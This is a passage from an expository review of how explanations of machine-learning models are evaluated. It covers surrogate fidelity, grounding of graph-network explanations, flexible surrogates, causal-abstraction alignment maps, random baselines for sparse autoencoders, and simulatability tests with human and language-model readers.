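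2. If it were completely faithful to what the original computes, it would equal the original.
3. Nobody would then need the original, only the explanation, and the original would have been interpretable to begin with.
4. But the original is a black box that people can't understand.
5. The explanation therefore can't be completely faithful, and must be wrong somewhere.

The weak point is the word "equal" in the second premise. Two descriptions can give the same output for every input and differ enormously in length. For example, a model might be stored as a table with one row for each combination of answers to 20 yes-or-no questions, or 1,048,576 rows, and output "approve" in exactly the rows with at least 11 yeses. The table is too long to read, but the function it computes is simple. The rule "approve if at least 11 answers are yes" has perfect fidelity, and it is highly informative because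 a reader can predict the output for any row by counting the yeses.

Rudin could reply that a black box, unless a company is keeping it secret, is by definition a function too complicated for anyone to comprehend. The argument is valid under that definition, but it covers only functions that have no short description, and nobody can tell by looking at a network's weights whether it computes such a function. Most functions probably have no short description. There are $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ ways to fill in the table above but fewer than $2^{1001}$ descriptions of up to 1,000 bits, so almost none of those ways can be described that briefly. Trained networks aren't random tables, and some may compute something simple, but an exact short description of a network that recognises photographs seems unlikely.

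A surrogate with perfect fidelity is therefore uninformative only if it is no easier to use than the original model. A search over K, the number of concepts, can produce such a surrogate. If the builder lets K rise to the number of activations in the last layer of an image network, a linear surrogate can reach 100% fidelity by treating each activation as a concept and reproducing the network's final step. To use it, the reader would have to add up thousands of unexplained numbers.

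The first half of Rudin's third premise holds. Anyone who finds a short rule with perfect fidelity, and who is free to choose, should replace the network with the rule. Rudin mainly recommends building readable models from the start. One example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 factors, and Rudin reports that three rules about age, sex and earlier offences are equally accurate. An auditor of somebody else's model can't replace it and still needs an explanation.

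#### When a surrogate is wrong a tenth of the time

Rudin also objects to imperfect fidelity. An explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of inputs is wrong on the other 10%, and if people can't tell which explanations are wrong, they can't trust any of them. But the builder can usually detect wrong outputs by running both models on the case at hand, and can withhold the explanation if the outputs differ. This check can't catch a surrogate that matches the model's output for the wrong reason.

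Rudin's example is a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in American data, so a surrogate could match the model fairly well with a rule based on race. A defendant would then hear that the model predicts an arrest because they are black, although the model doesn't use race. Rudin makes this criticism of the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores with race as one of the inputs and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin would call such surrogates trends or summaries of predictions rather than explanations.

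#### Useful simplifications

A more general reply to the demand for exactness is that scientists often explain things with models they know to be false. Physics students learn how a pendulum swings from a formula that ignores air resistance, and they learn more from it than they would from a complete account of every air molecule. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), the philosopher Will Fleisher applies this idea to surrogates and argues that an explanation can give real understanding of a model while misrepresenting parts of it.

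Suppose a loan model approves applicants who earn more than 40,000, with 300 exceptions for unusual combinations of circumstances. The one-line rule matches the model on 94% of applicants, and the rule with all its exceptions matches it on 100%. Most readers will predict the model's outputs better with the one-line rule, because they won't get through all the exceptions, but a builder who selects by fidelity would give them the full list.

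Physicists know when air resistance matters, so they know when to distrust a formula that ignores it, but the reader of a surrogate usually gets a single fidelity score and no list of exceptions. Reporting that the surrogate matches the model on 94% of applicants and mostly fails for the self-employed would be much closer to a scientific idealisation. An idealisation must also leave out only what the reader isn't asking about, so a rule based on race can't count as a harmless simplification when the question is whether the model uses race.

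An explanation can also leave out so much that it is no longer useful. A saliency map highlights the pixels that most influence a network's output. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Both maps may correctly locate the important pixels, but they don't explain why the network would choose one label over the other.

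### Concepts that readers can't find in the data

All of this assumes that readers see the same concepts that the surrogate uses. In practice, what a surrogate displays often differs from what it computes with. Ordinary fidelity scores don't measure grounding, the link between a concept in the surrogate and the input pattern shown to the reader as its meaning.

Geng and colleagues measured what happens when the displayed patterns have to do the work. Their LogicXGNN paper compares explainers that describe a graph neural network with logical rules, including GLGExplainer and a newer method called GraphTrail. Its main score, data-grounded fidelity, works like this:

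1. Replace every concept in the rules with the fragment of a graph that the reader sees for it.
2. Search for these fragments in each test graph, and mark each concept as present or absent.
3. Apply the rules. If exactly one class's rule holds, that class is the prediction. If no rule holds or several do, the result counts as wrong.
4. Compute the share of test graphs on which the prediction matches the network's label.

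The last step gives more weight to graphs from rarer classes:

$$\text{Fid}_D=\frac{\sum_G w_{y(G)}\,\mathbf 1\big[\hat y_{\text{rule}}(G)=y(G)\big]}{\sum_G w_{y(G)}}$$

where $y(G)$ is the network's label for graph $G$, $\hat y_{\text{rule}}(G)$ is the prediction from the rules, and $w$ is the weight of the class. The paper reports both kinds of fidelity, in per cent:

| Dataset | GLGExplainer, by concepts | GLGExplainer, by fragments | GraphTrail, by concepts | GraphTrail, by fragments | LogicXGNN, by fragments |
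|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 57.5 | 31.1 | 84.7 | 79.8 | 82.7 |
| Mutagenicity | 62.2 | 39.0 | 73.9 | 65.9 | 81.4 |
| BBBP | 52.5 | no rules | 97.2 | 50.0 | 85.3 |
| NCI1 | 58.1 | 9.6 | 68.7 | 60.0 | 73.8 |
| IMDB | 53.5 | 0.0 | 66.7 | 35.4 | 74.2 |

BBBP is about whether a molecule can pass from the blood into the brain, NCI1 is about activity against cancer, and IMDB consists of networks of film actors.

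GraphTrail's result on BBBP is the clearest case of an explanation that matches the model but is uninformative. Its concepts reproduce the network's label for 97.2% of molecules, but none of the fragments it displays is a valid piece of a molecule. GraphTrail gives a rule for only one class and assigns everything else to the other by default. Since no real molecule contains the fragments, a reader who applies the rule puts every molecule in the default class. The reader is then right about every molecule in one class and wrong about every molecule in the other, which gives an accuracy of exactly 50% when the classes have equal weight, no better than guessing without the explanation.

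The cause is a programming error. GraphTrail finds its concepts in computation trees, which record how the network passes information between neighbouring atoms, and then converts the trees into fragments for display. The conversion matches atoms to positions by their order in two lists. When the orders differ, it can produce impossible fragments, such as one with a hydrogen atom in a ring. GraphTrail's developers acknowledged the error to Geng and colleagues. They correctly pointed out that it doesn't affect their fidelity score, which uses the trees, but this is also why the score never revealed the error.

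The evidence on Mutagenicity is less consistent. According to the introduction of the LogicXGNN paper, GraphTrail's explanation has no chemically valid fragments, but the paper's results give an average validity of 61.9% over three runs. The introduction's description may refer to a single example. The introduction also gives 66% as GraphTrail's fidelity by concepts, but the full comparison lists that figure as fidelity by fragments. The measured averages are the better guide, and they show only a partial failure of grounding.

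GLGExplainer fails in a different way. All its fragments for Mutagenicity are valid, but a fragment displayed for one class can be part of a fragment displayed for the other. Any molecule with the larger fragment then satisfies both rules, and the result counts as wrong. The score can therefore fall to 39.0% with only two classes, and reversing the predictions wouldn't raise it to 61.0%. On IMDB, the displayed fragments matched no graph in the data, so the score was 0%. If one of GLGExplainer's clusters mixes several patterns, the displayed fragment represents only one of them.

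The comparison probably makes GLGExplainer look worse than it is. Geng and colleagues had to regenerate the local explanations it starts from, and they describe both tools involved as very sensitive to settings and random seeds. Their version reached only 57.5% fidelity by concepts on BAMultiShapes, against the 96% its developers reported, so some of the low grounded scores may reflect a weak reproduction rather than grounding. GraphTrail's scores are stronger evidence because its fidelity on BBBP was 97.2% before the drop.

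LogicXGNN avoids the problem by building its concepts from patterns in the training graphs. It describes each node by the shape of its neighbourhood and by whether a few of the network's activations for that node exceed a threshold. Each combination that occurs becomes a possible concept. A decision tree then turns the concepts into rules, and small additional trees describe each concept in terms a reader can check, such as "exactly one oxygen atom at this position".

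This also gives LogicXGNN a scoring advantage, because its concepts count as present if a graph satisfies these descriptions, whereas the other methods need an exact match with a displayed fragment. Geng and colleagues also report LogicXGNN's best result across several tree depths, so its scores may include some selection bias. A well-grounded explanation can still be long. For BAMultiShapes, at a depth of five, the rule for class 0 has ten alternative clauses, and one of its concepts is number 4,495.

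### Enough for the label, but not faithful

A fragment of a graph can be real, easy to find and sufficient for the network's label, yet explain the network poorly. Some graph networks produce their own explanations by extracting a small part of the graph and then predicting from that part alone. Azzolin and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, including perfect accuracy, the training of several such networks favours what they call trivial explanations. A trivial explanation is a smallest part of the graph that gets the same label as the whole, so it always agrees with the model's label.

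Their counterexample uses two classifiers, one that checks whether a graph has at least one link and one that checks whether every node has a link. Whenever both return yes, any single link is a trivial explanation for both, because two linked nodes on their own satisfy either condition. The two classifiers therefore share all their trivial explanations on every graph where they agree, so these explanations fail the minimum condition for being informative. Pooling local explanations from many graphs into a global one, as GLGExplainer does, doesn't help if the local explanations are identical for both classifiers.

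Explanations of negative answers can be even stranger. In a graph of three nodes with only two of them linked, the second classifier answers no because the third node has no link. It also answers no for any of the three nodes alone, so all three are equally good trivial explanations, even though a reader would expect to see the unlinked node.

Azzolin and colleagues then score trivial explanations for faithfulness, which they measure as the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity. Sufficiency is high if changing the rest of the graph preserves the label, and necessity is high if changing the explanation alters it. If either is zero, faithfulness is zero. Suppose the graph is a triangle, the classifier checks for at least one link, and the explanation is one side of the triangle. Changing the other two sides never alters the label, so sufficiency is 1. Deleting the explanation leaves two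 links, so the label stays the same, necessity is 0, and faithfulness is therefore 0.

The single link is still informative. A reader who knows that it is the smallest part of the graph with the same label can predict that the classifier will answer yes to a graph with just one link, and can rule out a classifier that looks for triangles. To get a faithfulness score above zero, the explanation would have to include every link in the graph. If the graph had 1,000 links, hardly anyone would guess from the full list that one is enough. The faithfulness score therefore doesn't reliably show how informative an explanation is.

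Prime implicant explanations are stricter and can distinguish the two classifiers. Each is a minimal part of the graph that keeps the label no matter how much of the rest is added back. For the triangle, one link is enough if the classifier requires only one link in the graph. If the classifier requires every node to have a link, the explanation must contain two sides, because with only one, the third node could be added back without a link. Where the label depends only on whether some pattern is present, such as a nitro group, trivial explanations are already prime implicants. For other tasks, the computation needed to find prime implicants generally grows exponentially, and the explanations can be too large to read.

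## Flexible surrogates that score well with meaningless concepts

An explanation can look short because most of its complexity lies outside the part that readers see. A grid search over K limits the number of concepts, but not the complexity of the rule that measures them in an input or the function that turns their strengths into an output. If either is flexible enough, the surrogate can match the model closely with meaningless concepts.

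Suppose an image network has 100 classes, and a surrogate describes each photograph by a single number between 0 and 1, labelled "texture". If a large neural network computes that number, it can learn to give 0.005 for cats, 0.015 for dogs and so on. The output function then looks up the class from the number. This surrogate has K = 1 and could have almost perfect fidelity on new photographs. A complicated output function can have a similar effect when the measuring rule is simple. Kumar and Ahuja argue that the output function should be as simple as possible, because it represents the mental work a reader must do to get from the explanation to the output.

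### The same concepts with three output functions

Kumar and Ahuja tested this on a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into 101 classes. They gave each class one concept, which is a direction in the network's last-layer activations. They also gave each concept an importance, a number that shows the reader how much it counts. They then compared three surrogates that turn concepts into outputs.

The paper's own surrogate, SURF (short for Surrogate Faithfulness), is the weighted sum of concept strengths given earlier, with the importances shown to the reader as its weights. It has no learned parameters and takes about 200 arithmetic operations per photograph. The surrogate from ICE, a method based on matrix factorisation, rebuilds the network's activations from the concept strengths and runs the network's last layer on the result, which takes 614,000 operations. ConceptSHAP's surrogate rebuilds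 the activations using a small neural network with about a million learned parameters, and takes 205 million operations. All three use one concept per class, so they would be equally complex in a search over K.

For the sanity check, Kumar and Ahuja made three explanations whose order of quality they knew in advance. The perfect one copies its directions and importances from the weights of the network's last layer. Another keeps those directions but draws the importances at random, and the last draws both at random. They scored each explanation by label match and by SURF's two error measures, the probability and logit errors described earlier. The results, averaged over ten runs, were:

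| Explanation | Surrogate | Label match | Probability error | Logit error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | SURF | 100% | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| Perfect | ICE | 100% | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| Perfect | ConceptSHAP | 9.0% | 0.865 | 1.97 |
| Random importances | SURF | 97.5% | 0.862 | 2.70 |
| Random importances | ICE | 100% | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| Random importances | ConceptSHAP | 9.0% | 0.865 | 1.97 |
| Fully random | SURF | 1.3% | 0.883 | 3.17 |
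| Fully random | ICE | 3.3% | 0.882 | 3.17 |
| Fully random | ConceptSHAP | 97.6% | 0.125 | 168.2 |

A builder who chose concepts by the label match of ConceptSHAP's surrogate would pick random concepts over perfect ones. The 9.0% match with perfect concepts must be a failure of training, because the surrogate could in principle reproduce the network exactly from them just by rescaling their strengths. The 97.6% match with random concepts also depends on training. When Kumar and Ahuja trained the same surrogate to minimise the gaps between logits, its label match was about 6% for both perfect and random concepts. A flexible surrogate's score can therefore depend more on how its training went than on its concepts. The builder could have noticed the problem from the logit error of 168.2, but only if they had measured it.

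ICE's surrogate detects random concepts but not random importances, because it never uses the importances. An explanation could therefore rank the concepts in a meaningless order and still get a perfect score.

SURF detects both, but only if the builder compares probabilities as well as top labels. With random importances, the surrogate's top label still matches the network's 97.5% of the time. But the errors suggest that the network gives its top class a probability of about 0.89, while the surrogate gives that class only about 0.03. The surrogate's probabilities are therefore almost uniform, since 101 equally likely classes would each get about 0.01.

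SURF gives the perfect explanation a perfect score partly because its formula has the same form as the network's last layer. It works only at that layer, because the path from an earlier layer to the output is nonlinear, and a weighted sum can't reproduce it exactly even with the right concepts.

Kumar and Ahuja also used SURF to score seven existing methods on the same network, with five concepts per class. ICE's explanations had a label match of 98.9% but a probability error of 0.628. Sparse autoencoders did best, with a label match of 99.2% and a probability error of 0.195. Kumar and Ahuja concluded that none of the seven was faithful. This is somewhat harsh on methods like ICE, whose importances estimate how sensitive the output is to a concept and were never meant as weights in a sum. But a reader who used them as weights would make the same errors.

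### Matching a network to an algorithm

A similar problem arises in research on how networks work internally when the method of measurement is flexible. Researchers explain a network with an algorithm that has named intermediate steps, and claim that the network carries out the same steps. Causal abstraction makes this claim testable by defining a network as implementing an algorithm if changing a step in the algorithm and changing the corresponding part of the network always have the same effect on the output. Researchers test this with the interchange interventions described earlier, which copy an internal value from one run into another.

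The value of a step is seldom stored in a single neuron, so researchers first have to find where it is. They train an alignment map, an invertible function φ that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the value. A test then has four steps:

1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and convert both sets of activations with φ.
2. Replace the chosen coordinates of the base run with those of the source run.
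3. Convert the result back with $\varphi^{-1}$ and let the network finish its computation.
4. Check whether the output is what the algorithm gives after the same replacement.

The share of successful tests is the interchange intervention accuracy. In most studies φ is linear, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, a perfect alignment exists between any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

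- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- Every layer produces different activations for different inputs.
- At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third conditions suggest why this works. If each input produces different activations, φ can use them to identify the input. If every possible output has activations that produce it, $\varphi^{-1}$ can send every combination of coordinates to activations that give the output the algorithm requires. The map can therefore contain the whole algorithm, effectively as a lookup table, and the network only has to pass on the result. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

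Their experiments show that people often can. One task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben were at the market, and Ben gave an apple to", where the answer is "Anna". The algorithm has one intermediate step, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The networks were Pythia language models of four sizes, the two smallest of which never learned the task. The algorithm aligned perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size when the map was flexible, made from a reversible neural network. It also aligned with the two small models after training, though less well.

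The last of the five conditions excludes networks that can't do the task, so these results go beyond the theorem. The condition matters because converting activations with φ and back changes nothing, so without a replacement the network still gives its own wrong answer. The accuracy measures what happens after a replacement, when the map can supply the answer. Researchers should therefore always report how well the network does the task on its own.

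The largest of the four models, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task at about training step 3,000. An eight-layer map gave almost perfect alignment throughout training, including before the first step. The accuracy of a linear map rose roughly in line with the model's own ability, which makes the linear map much more useful as evidence. Its accuracy was still sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task. The algorithm has one intermediate step in every case, so counting its steps wouldn't distinguish these maps.

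A flexible map can also erase real differences between layers. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network to detect when two pairs of vectors match, meaning that the vectors are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, the algorithm that first checks each pair for equality aligned well in the early layers and much less well in the third. With flexible maps, it aligned almost perfectly in all of them. One algorithm, which copies the first vector, stayed at about 50% with every map they tried, probably because even the flexible map was too small. The claim about "any algorithm" is therefore only that an alignment exists, and a given map may not find it.

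A stricter test used sentences with names that were not in the training data, and the flexible map's accuracy was low. A map that captured how the network represents the order of names should work for any names, so the low accuracy suggests memorisation. Researchers can run this test without knowing how the network encodes the step.

The dilemma in the title is that linear maps may miss steps that a network encodes nonlinearly, while unrestricted maps find every step in every network. Sutter and colleagues offer no general rule for choosing between them. They recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe that the network encodes the relevant information linearly, and otherwise recommend balancing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

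### Parasite features

Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that a linear map can join two unrelated directions in a network's activations and make them look like one meaningful step. One direction separates inputs by some property, such as whether a sentence is about a man or a woman. The other influences some output, such as whether the next verb is singular or plural. In English, gender has no bearing on verb number, and a competent language model doesn't connect them.

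Two coordinates are enough to show how a linear map can create the connection. Let *u* be −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, and let the model choose a plural verb when *s* is above zero. All the sentences have singular subjects, so *s* is −1. The map defines new coordinates

$$a=u+\tfrac14 s,\qquad b=u-\tfrac14 s$$

A sentence about a man has *a* = −1.25 and *b* = −0.75, and a sentence about a woman has *a* = 0.75 and *b* = 1.25. Copying *a* from the woman's sentence into the man's gives *a* = 0.75 and *b* = −0.75. Converting back gives $s=2(a-b)=3$, so the model now chooses a plural verb. Copying *a* from another sentence about a man changes nothing. The test therefore makes the subject's gender appear to control the verb, although the model never uses *u* to choose the verb.

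Sutter and colleagues call the coordinate *a* in such a case a parasite feature. They proved that a suitable invertible linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output strongly enough. A similar result holds for pure rotations under stricter conditions. In experiments, they found the false link between gender and verbs in Pythia-1b using rotations followed by a linear map on two coordinates, a small step beyond the usual method.

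A more worrying case involved carrying in addition. Someone who adds 38 and 45 carries a one from the units to the tens, and a benchmark for this kind of research had proposed that language models do the same. Rotations had failed to find the carry in Llama-3.1-8B. The slightly more flexible map found it, in the sense that replacing the supposed carry changed the tens digit as it should. But deleting the two coordinates lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The same direction could also be linked to changes of amounts other than ten, which no method of carrying would need.

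The deletion test isn't conclusive, because models can compensate for deleted parts and the drop to 98.8% is somewhat larger than random deletions usually produce. Deleting random pairs of coordinates left accuracy at 99.12%, with a standard deviation of 0.13. Plotting the model's output across the plane of the two coordinates provides another check. For ordinary subject-verb number agreement, the sentences already lie in the region that produces their own verb form. In the parasitic cases, all the inputs lie in a region where the output doesn't change, and the direction that separates them is at right angles to the direction that changes the output.

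### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

The dictionary of a sparse autoencoder can contain more than 70,000 directions, of which perhaps 160 are active at once. The choice of active directions can carry about 1,640 bits, not counting their strengths. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the network itself uses these directions.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues first tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations whose true directions they knew. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each example from about 20 of them, with some directions much more common than others. A direction counted as recovered if the autoencoder's dictionary contained a close match. All four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions,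 nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while the other three recovered almost none but still explained about 67% of the variance.

Nobody knows the true directions in real language models, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with three versions whose learning they restricted. The frozen decoder keeps its dictionary of directions at random starting values. The soft-frozen decoder can adjust each direction, but the result must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random start. The frozen encoder keeps random rules for how strongly each direction responds to an input. The remaining parts of each version train as usual.

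The best of these baselines scored almost as well as the trained autoencoder on three common tests with the language model Gemma-2-2B. In the interpretability test, a language model describes what activates a feature (one entry in the dictionary), and the score measures how well another model can predict from that description when the feature is active. The baseline scored 0.87 and the trained autoencoder 0.90. On sparse probing, which predicts a topic or sentiment from a single feature, they scored 0.69 and 0.72. On causal editing, where the aim is to change one fact in the model's output without disturbing others, they scored 0.73 and 0.72.

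These pairs make the baselines look stronger than any one of them is. The results for one type of autoencoder, with 160 active features, show the difference:

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

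The probing score of 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score of 0.73 from the soft-frozen one. Across two language models, the trained autoencoders had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, higher probing scores in 21 and higher editing scores in 20. Training improves the features, but the scores don't reliably measure by how much.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a meaningful direction, so the decoder can still learn a good deal. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a dictionary is extremely unlikely to contain a close match for an arbitrary true direction, but a loose match could still help with probing or editing. Results with a stricter limit partly answer this objection. With a minimum similarity of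 0.95, explained variance fell to 0.691, but the editing score was still 0.681 and the probing score 0.637.

A simpler explanation for the high probing scores is that a dictionary with tens of thousands of features will contain some that correlate with any given topic by chance. This resembles the selection bias from choosing the best of many surrogates, except that the chance correlation can persist on new data if the feature responds to words associated with the topic. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

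#### Randomising the original model

Another baseline randomises the model being explained instead of the autoencoder. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. Features from the trained and random versions had similar interpretability scores in the larger models, but the random version scored lower in the smallest model. As a control, they gave each word a new random code every time it occurred, and scores fell to about chance.

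These features can be easy to describe because the text itself has structure. A random network still gives the same word the same code each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to "Tuesday", and a language model can describe that feature accurately. But the description reflects the input, not anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. The spread grew in later layers of the trained models, as expected if the features became more abstract, but stayed low in the random ones, where many features responded to only one or a few words.

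#### Scores that separate trained from untrained

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) developed two scores that, for image models, reliably distinguish trained autoencoders from untrained ones. None of the other scores they checked did so. Both new scores rely on people's labels for what each image contains.

One score measures how well features match the labels. A single label may correspond to several features, for example if one responds to red wings and another to red heads when the label is "red". The method therefore builds a group of features one at a time, each time adding the feature that best covers the labelled images still missing, and stops when the match no longer improves. It counts the group as active if any of its features is. Larger dictionaries offer more features to choose from and so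 score higher by chance, which Klotz and colleagues correct by subtracting the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size:

$$\Delta\text{MATCH}=\text{MATCH}_{\text{trained}}-\text{MATCH}_{\text{untrained}}$$

The other score, TAPAScore, uses pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one. It measures whether the features matched to "striped" switch on and those matched to "plain" switch off. This rules out features that merely occur alongside stripes, for instance because striped birds in the data tend to sit in trees. Larger dictionaries generally matched the labels better but responded less reliably to these changes, so Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes. Neither score counts meaningful features that nobody labeled.

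### Running the grid with random concepts

A builder who chooses K by fidelity can apply the same kind of subtraction without any labels. For each K on the list, the builder fits the surrogate once with the real concepts and several times with random ones, and reports the margin:

$$M(K)=F_{\text{val}}(g_K)-\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}F_{\text{val}}\big(g_K^{(r)}\big)$$

where $g_K^{(r)}$ is the surrogate fitted to the *r*-th set of K random concepts. Everything else must stay the same, including the type of output function, the training data and the amount of tuning.

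A simple case shows why the margin can fall while fidelity rises. Suppose the model's output is a weighted sum of *d* activations that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. A linear surrogate fitted to K random directions will then have an average R² of K/*d*, given enough data. With *d* = 40 and invented scores for the real concepts, the grid might look like this:

| K | R², real concepts | R², random concepts | Margin | Share of random concepts' error removed |
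|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | undefined |

Selecting by fidelity gives K = 40, but any 40 independent directions would do equally well, so the score provides no evidence for the concepts. The margin is largest at K = 10, while the last column, which is Burger's target-model skill with the random surrogate as its reference, favours K = 20. Because these two measures disagree, it is better to publish both fidelity curves than only the K with the largest margin. In real networks, the activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others. If the output depends mainly on the high-variance directions, random concepts will do better than K/*d*.

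The random concepts should be as strong as possible, because a weak baseline makes the real ones look better than they are. In the tests on Gemma-2-2B, the frozen decoder explained 43% of the variance when Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions uniformly at random, and 57% when they drew them to follow the variation in the model's activations. For a surrogate built on clusters, a fair baseline might use random inputs as the cluster centres. If the surrogate shows importances, the builder should also test a version with the real concepts and random importances.

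Random draws also provide a significance test. The builder runs the entire grid 19 times with random concepts, picks the best K each time, and compares the 19 best scores with the best score for the real concepts. If the real concepts were no better than random ones, they would come first out of 20 only 5% of the time. Because every run includes the choice of K, selection bias affects all 20 scores alike. The test takes little compute for a weighted sum but a lot for a surrogate that takes hours to train.

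A small margin over random concepts may mean that the output function is flexible enough to do well with any concepts, even if the builder's concepts are meaningful. The builder can check this by repeating the test with a simpler function, such as a weighted sum or a shallow tree. A large margin shows that the concepts contain more information about the output than random ones do, but clusters that merely restate the network's labels would also produce a large margin, since three random directions could hardly match them.

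## What a reader gains, and how many concepts a reader can use

If a surrogate's concepts beat random ones, they contain information about the output, but readers may still be unable to use it. The direct test is to have readers predict the original model's outputs and count how often they are right. Simulatability is how correctly and efficiently they can do this. The reader's gain, defined earlier, is $A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}$, the share of correct predictions with the explanation minus the share without it.

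Both groups of readers must know the model's output on the explained input. Suppose a bank's model rejects an applicant, and readers have to predict its decision on a similar applicant. In this invented case, readers who don't know the first decision are right 55% of the time. Those who know it are right 80% of the time, mostly by guessing that the decision will be the same, and those who also have the explanation are right 82% of the time, a gain of 2 points. If the baseline readers didn't know the first decision, the gain would appear to be 27 points, and an explanation that only said "rejected" would produce a gain of 25.

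The test inputs must also differ from the explained one, because an explanation such as "income too low" gives away the model's output for that input. Some of them should change the output, or readers could succeed by repeating the original one. But they shouldn't differ too much. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) repeats an example from earlier work in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea one. To predict whether the model will say a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, a reader has to know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't cover.

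### Language models as readers

Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, used language models in place of people to compare concept-based explanations of text classifiers. One classifier named a person's occupation from a short biography. The test has three phases:

1. The simulated reader gets a description of the task. It also gets the important concepts, each shown as the words that activate it most, and how strongly each counts for or against a class.
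2. It gets 20 texts with the classifier's outputs, in some versions along with the concepts that mattered for each text.
3. It predicts the classifier's outputs on 20 new texts, with no explanation of those texts.

Baseline readers get the same prompts without the concepts. The classifier is wrong on half of the 40 texts, so a reader who always gives the true answer will match the classifier about half the time.

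Poché and colleagues tried 3, 5, 10, 20, 50, 150 and 500 concepts. For each dataset and method, they chose the number with the best simulatability on two validation sets of 40 texts, and they used five other sets for the results. This is a grid search over the number of concepts, K, that maximizes the reader's success instead of fidelity. Each setting has only 40 validation predictions, so at 60% accuracy the standard error is nearly 8 points. The choice between neighbouring values of K is therefore noisy unless it pools results from many settings.

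The best K was often very high, which Poché and colleagues attribute to showing only the most important concepts. A concept appears in the prompt only if it has more than 5% of the total importance for at least one class. At most 19 concepts can pass this threshold for any one class, even when K is 500. If all 500 were equally important, each would have 0.2% and the reader would see none of them.

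The number of concepts extracted and the number displayed are therefore separate choices. Extracting more concepts can make each one cleaner without lengthening the list people read. But a fidelity score computed with all 500 concepts doesn't apply to the dozen on display. To score the displayed dozen, the builder can fix the undisplayed concepts at their average values and measure fidelity again.

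Across all settings, matrix factorisation ranked first. Sparse autoencoders tied for second with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions. Principal component analysis and the closely related singular value decomposition (SVD) ranked below giving the reader no explanation, although SVD did better on several standard metrics. Still, methods that ranked higher on faithfulness measures tended to rank higher on simulatability.

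Explanations clearly helped the simulated readers only when Poché and colleagues hid the class names, for example by replacing "surgeon" with "Class_0". With the real names, the readers seemed to solve the task themselves and ignore the concepts.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) broadly reproduced the ranking and found a problem with both versions of the test. With real class names, a reader that had only those names scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Perfect answers to the task itself would score 0.5, so this reader must have shared at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. That left little for an explanation to add. In a test with dentists, physicians and surgeons, two methods both scored 0.712, although one described the dentist class by words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth" and the other gave only "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as evidence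 against it.

Hiding the class names created another shortcut. The 2026 study added a baseline whose concepts are simply the classes, so that the explanation links Class_0 to the concept "surgeon". This baseline beat every real method, though it contains no information about how the classifier works. It restates the output, as some clusters do, and a search over K could end up favoring concepts because they are close to class names. Poché and colleagues recommend including this baseline in every comparison, testing on more of the classifier's mistakes, and using tasks that are hard to solve without help. Gains were clearest for emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance. Their simulated readers were fairly small models without step-by-step reasoning, and stronger models might use explanations better but also need them less.

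### Explanations that language models give of themselves

Mayne and colleagues measured the gain from explanations that language models write for their own answers. These explanations aren't surrogates and have no K, but the design would work for surrogates too. The questions came from seven datasets. Most were tables whose records the researchers turned into short descriptions, such as a patient's symptoms with a question about heart disease. Each test input was another entry from the same dataset, which avoids impossible combinations of features, and in most cases it differed from the explained input in at most two features. Eighteen models answered the questions and explained their answers. Five language models then predicted the eighteen models' answers on 7,000 pairs of inputs, with and without the explanations.

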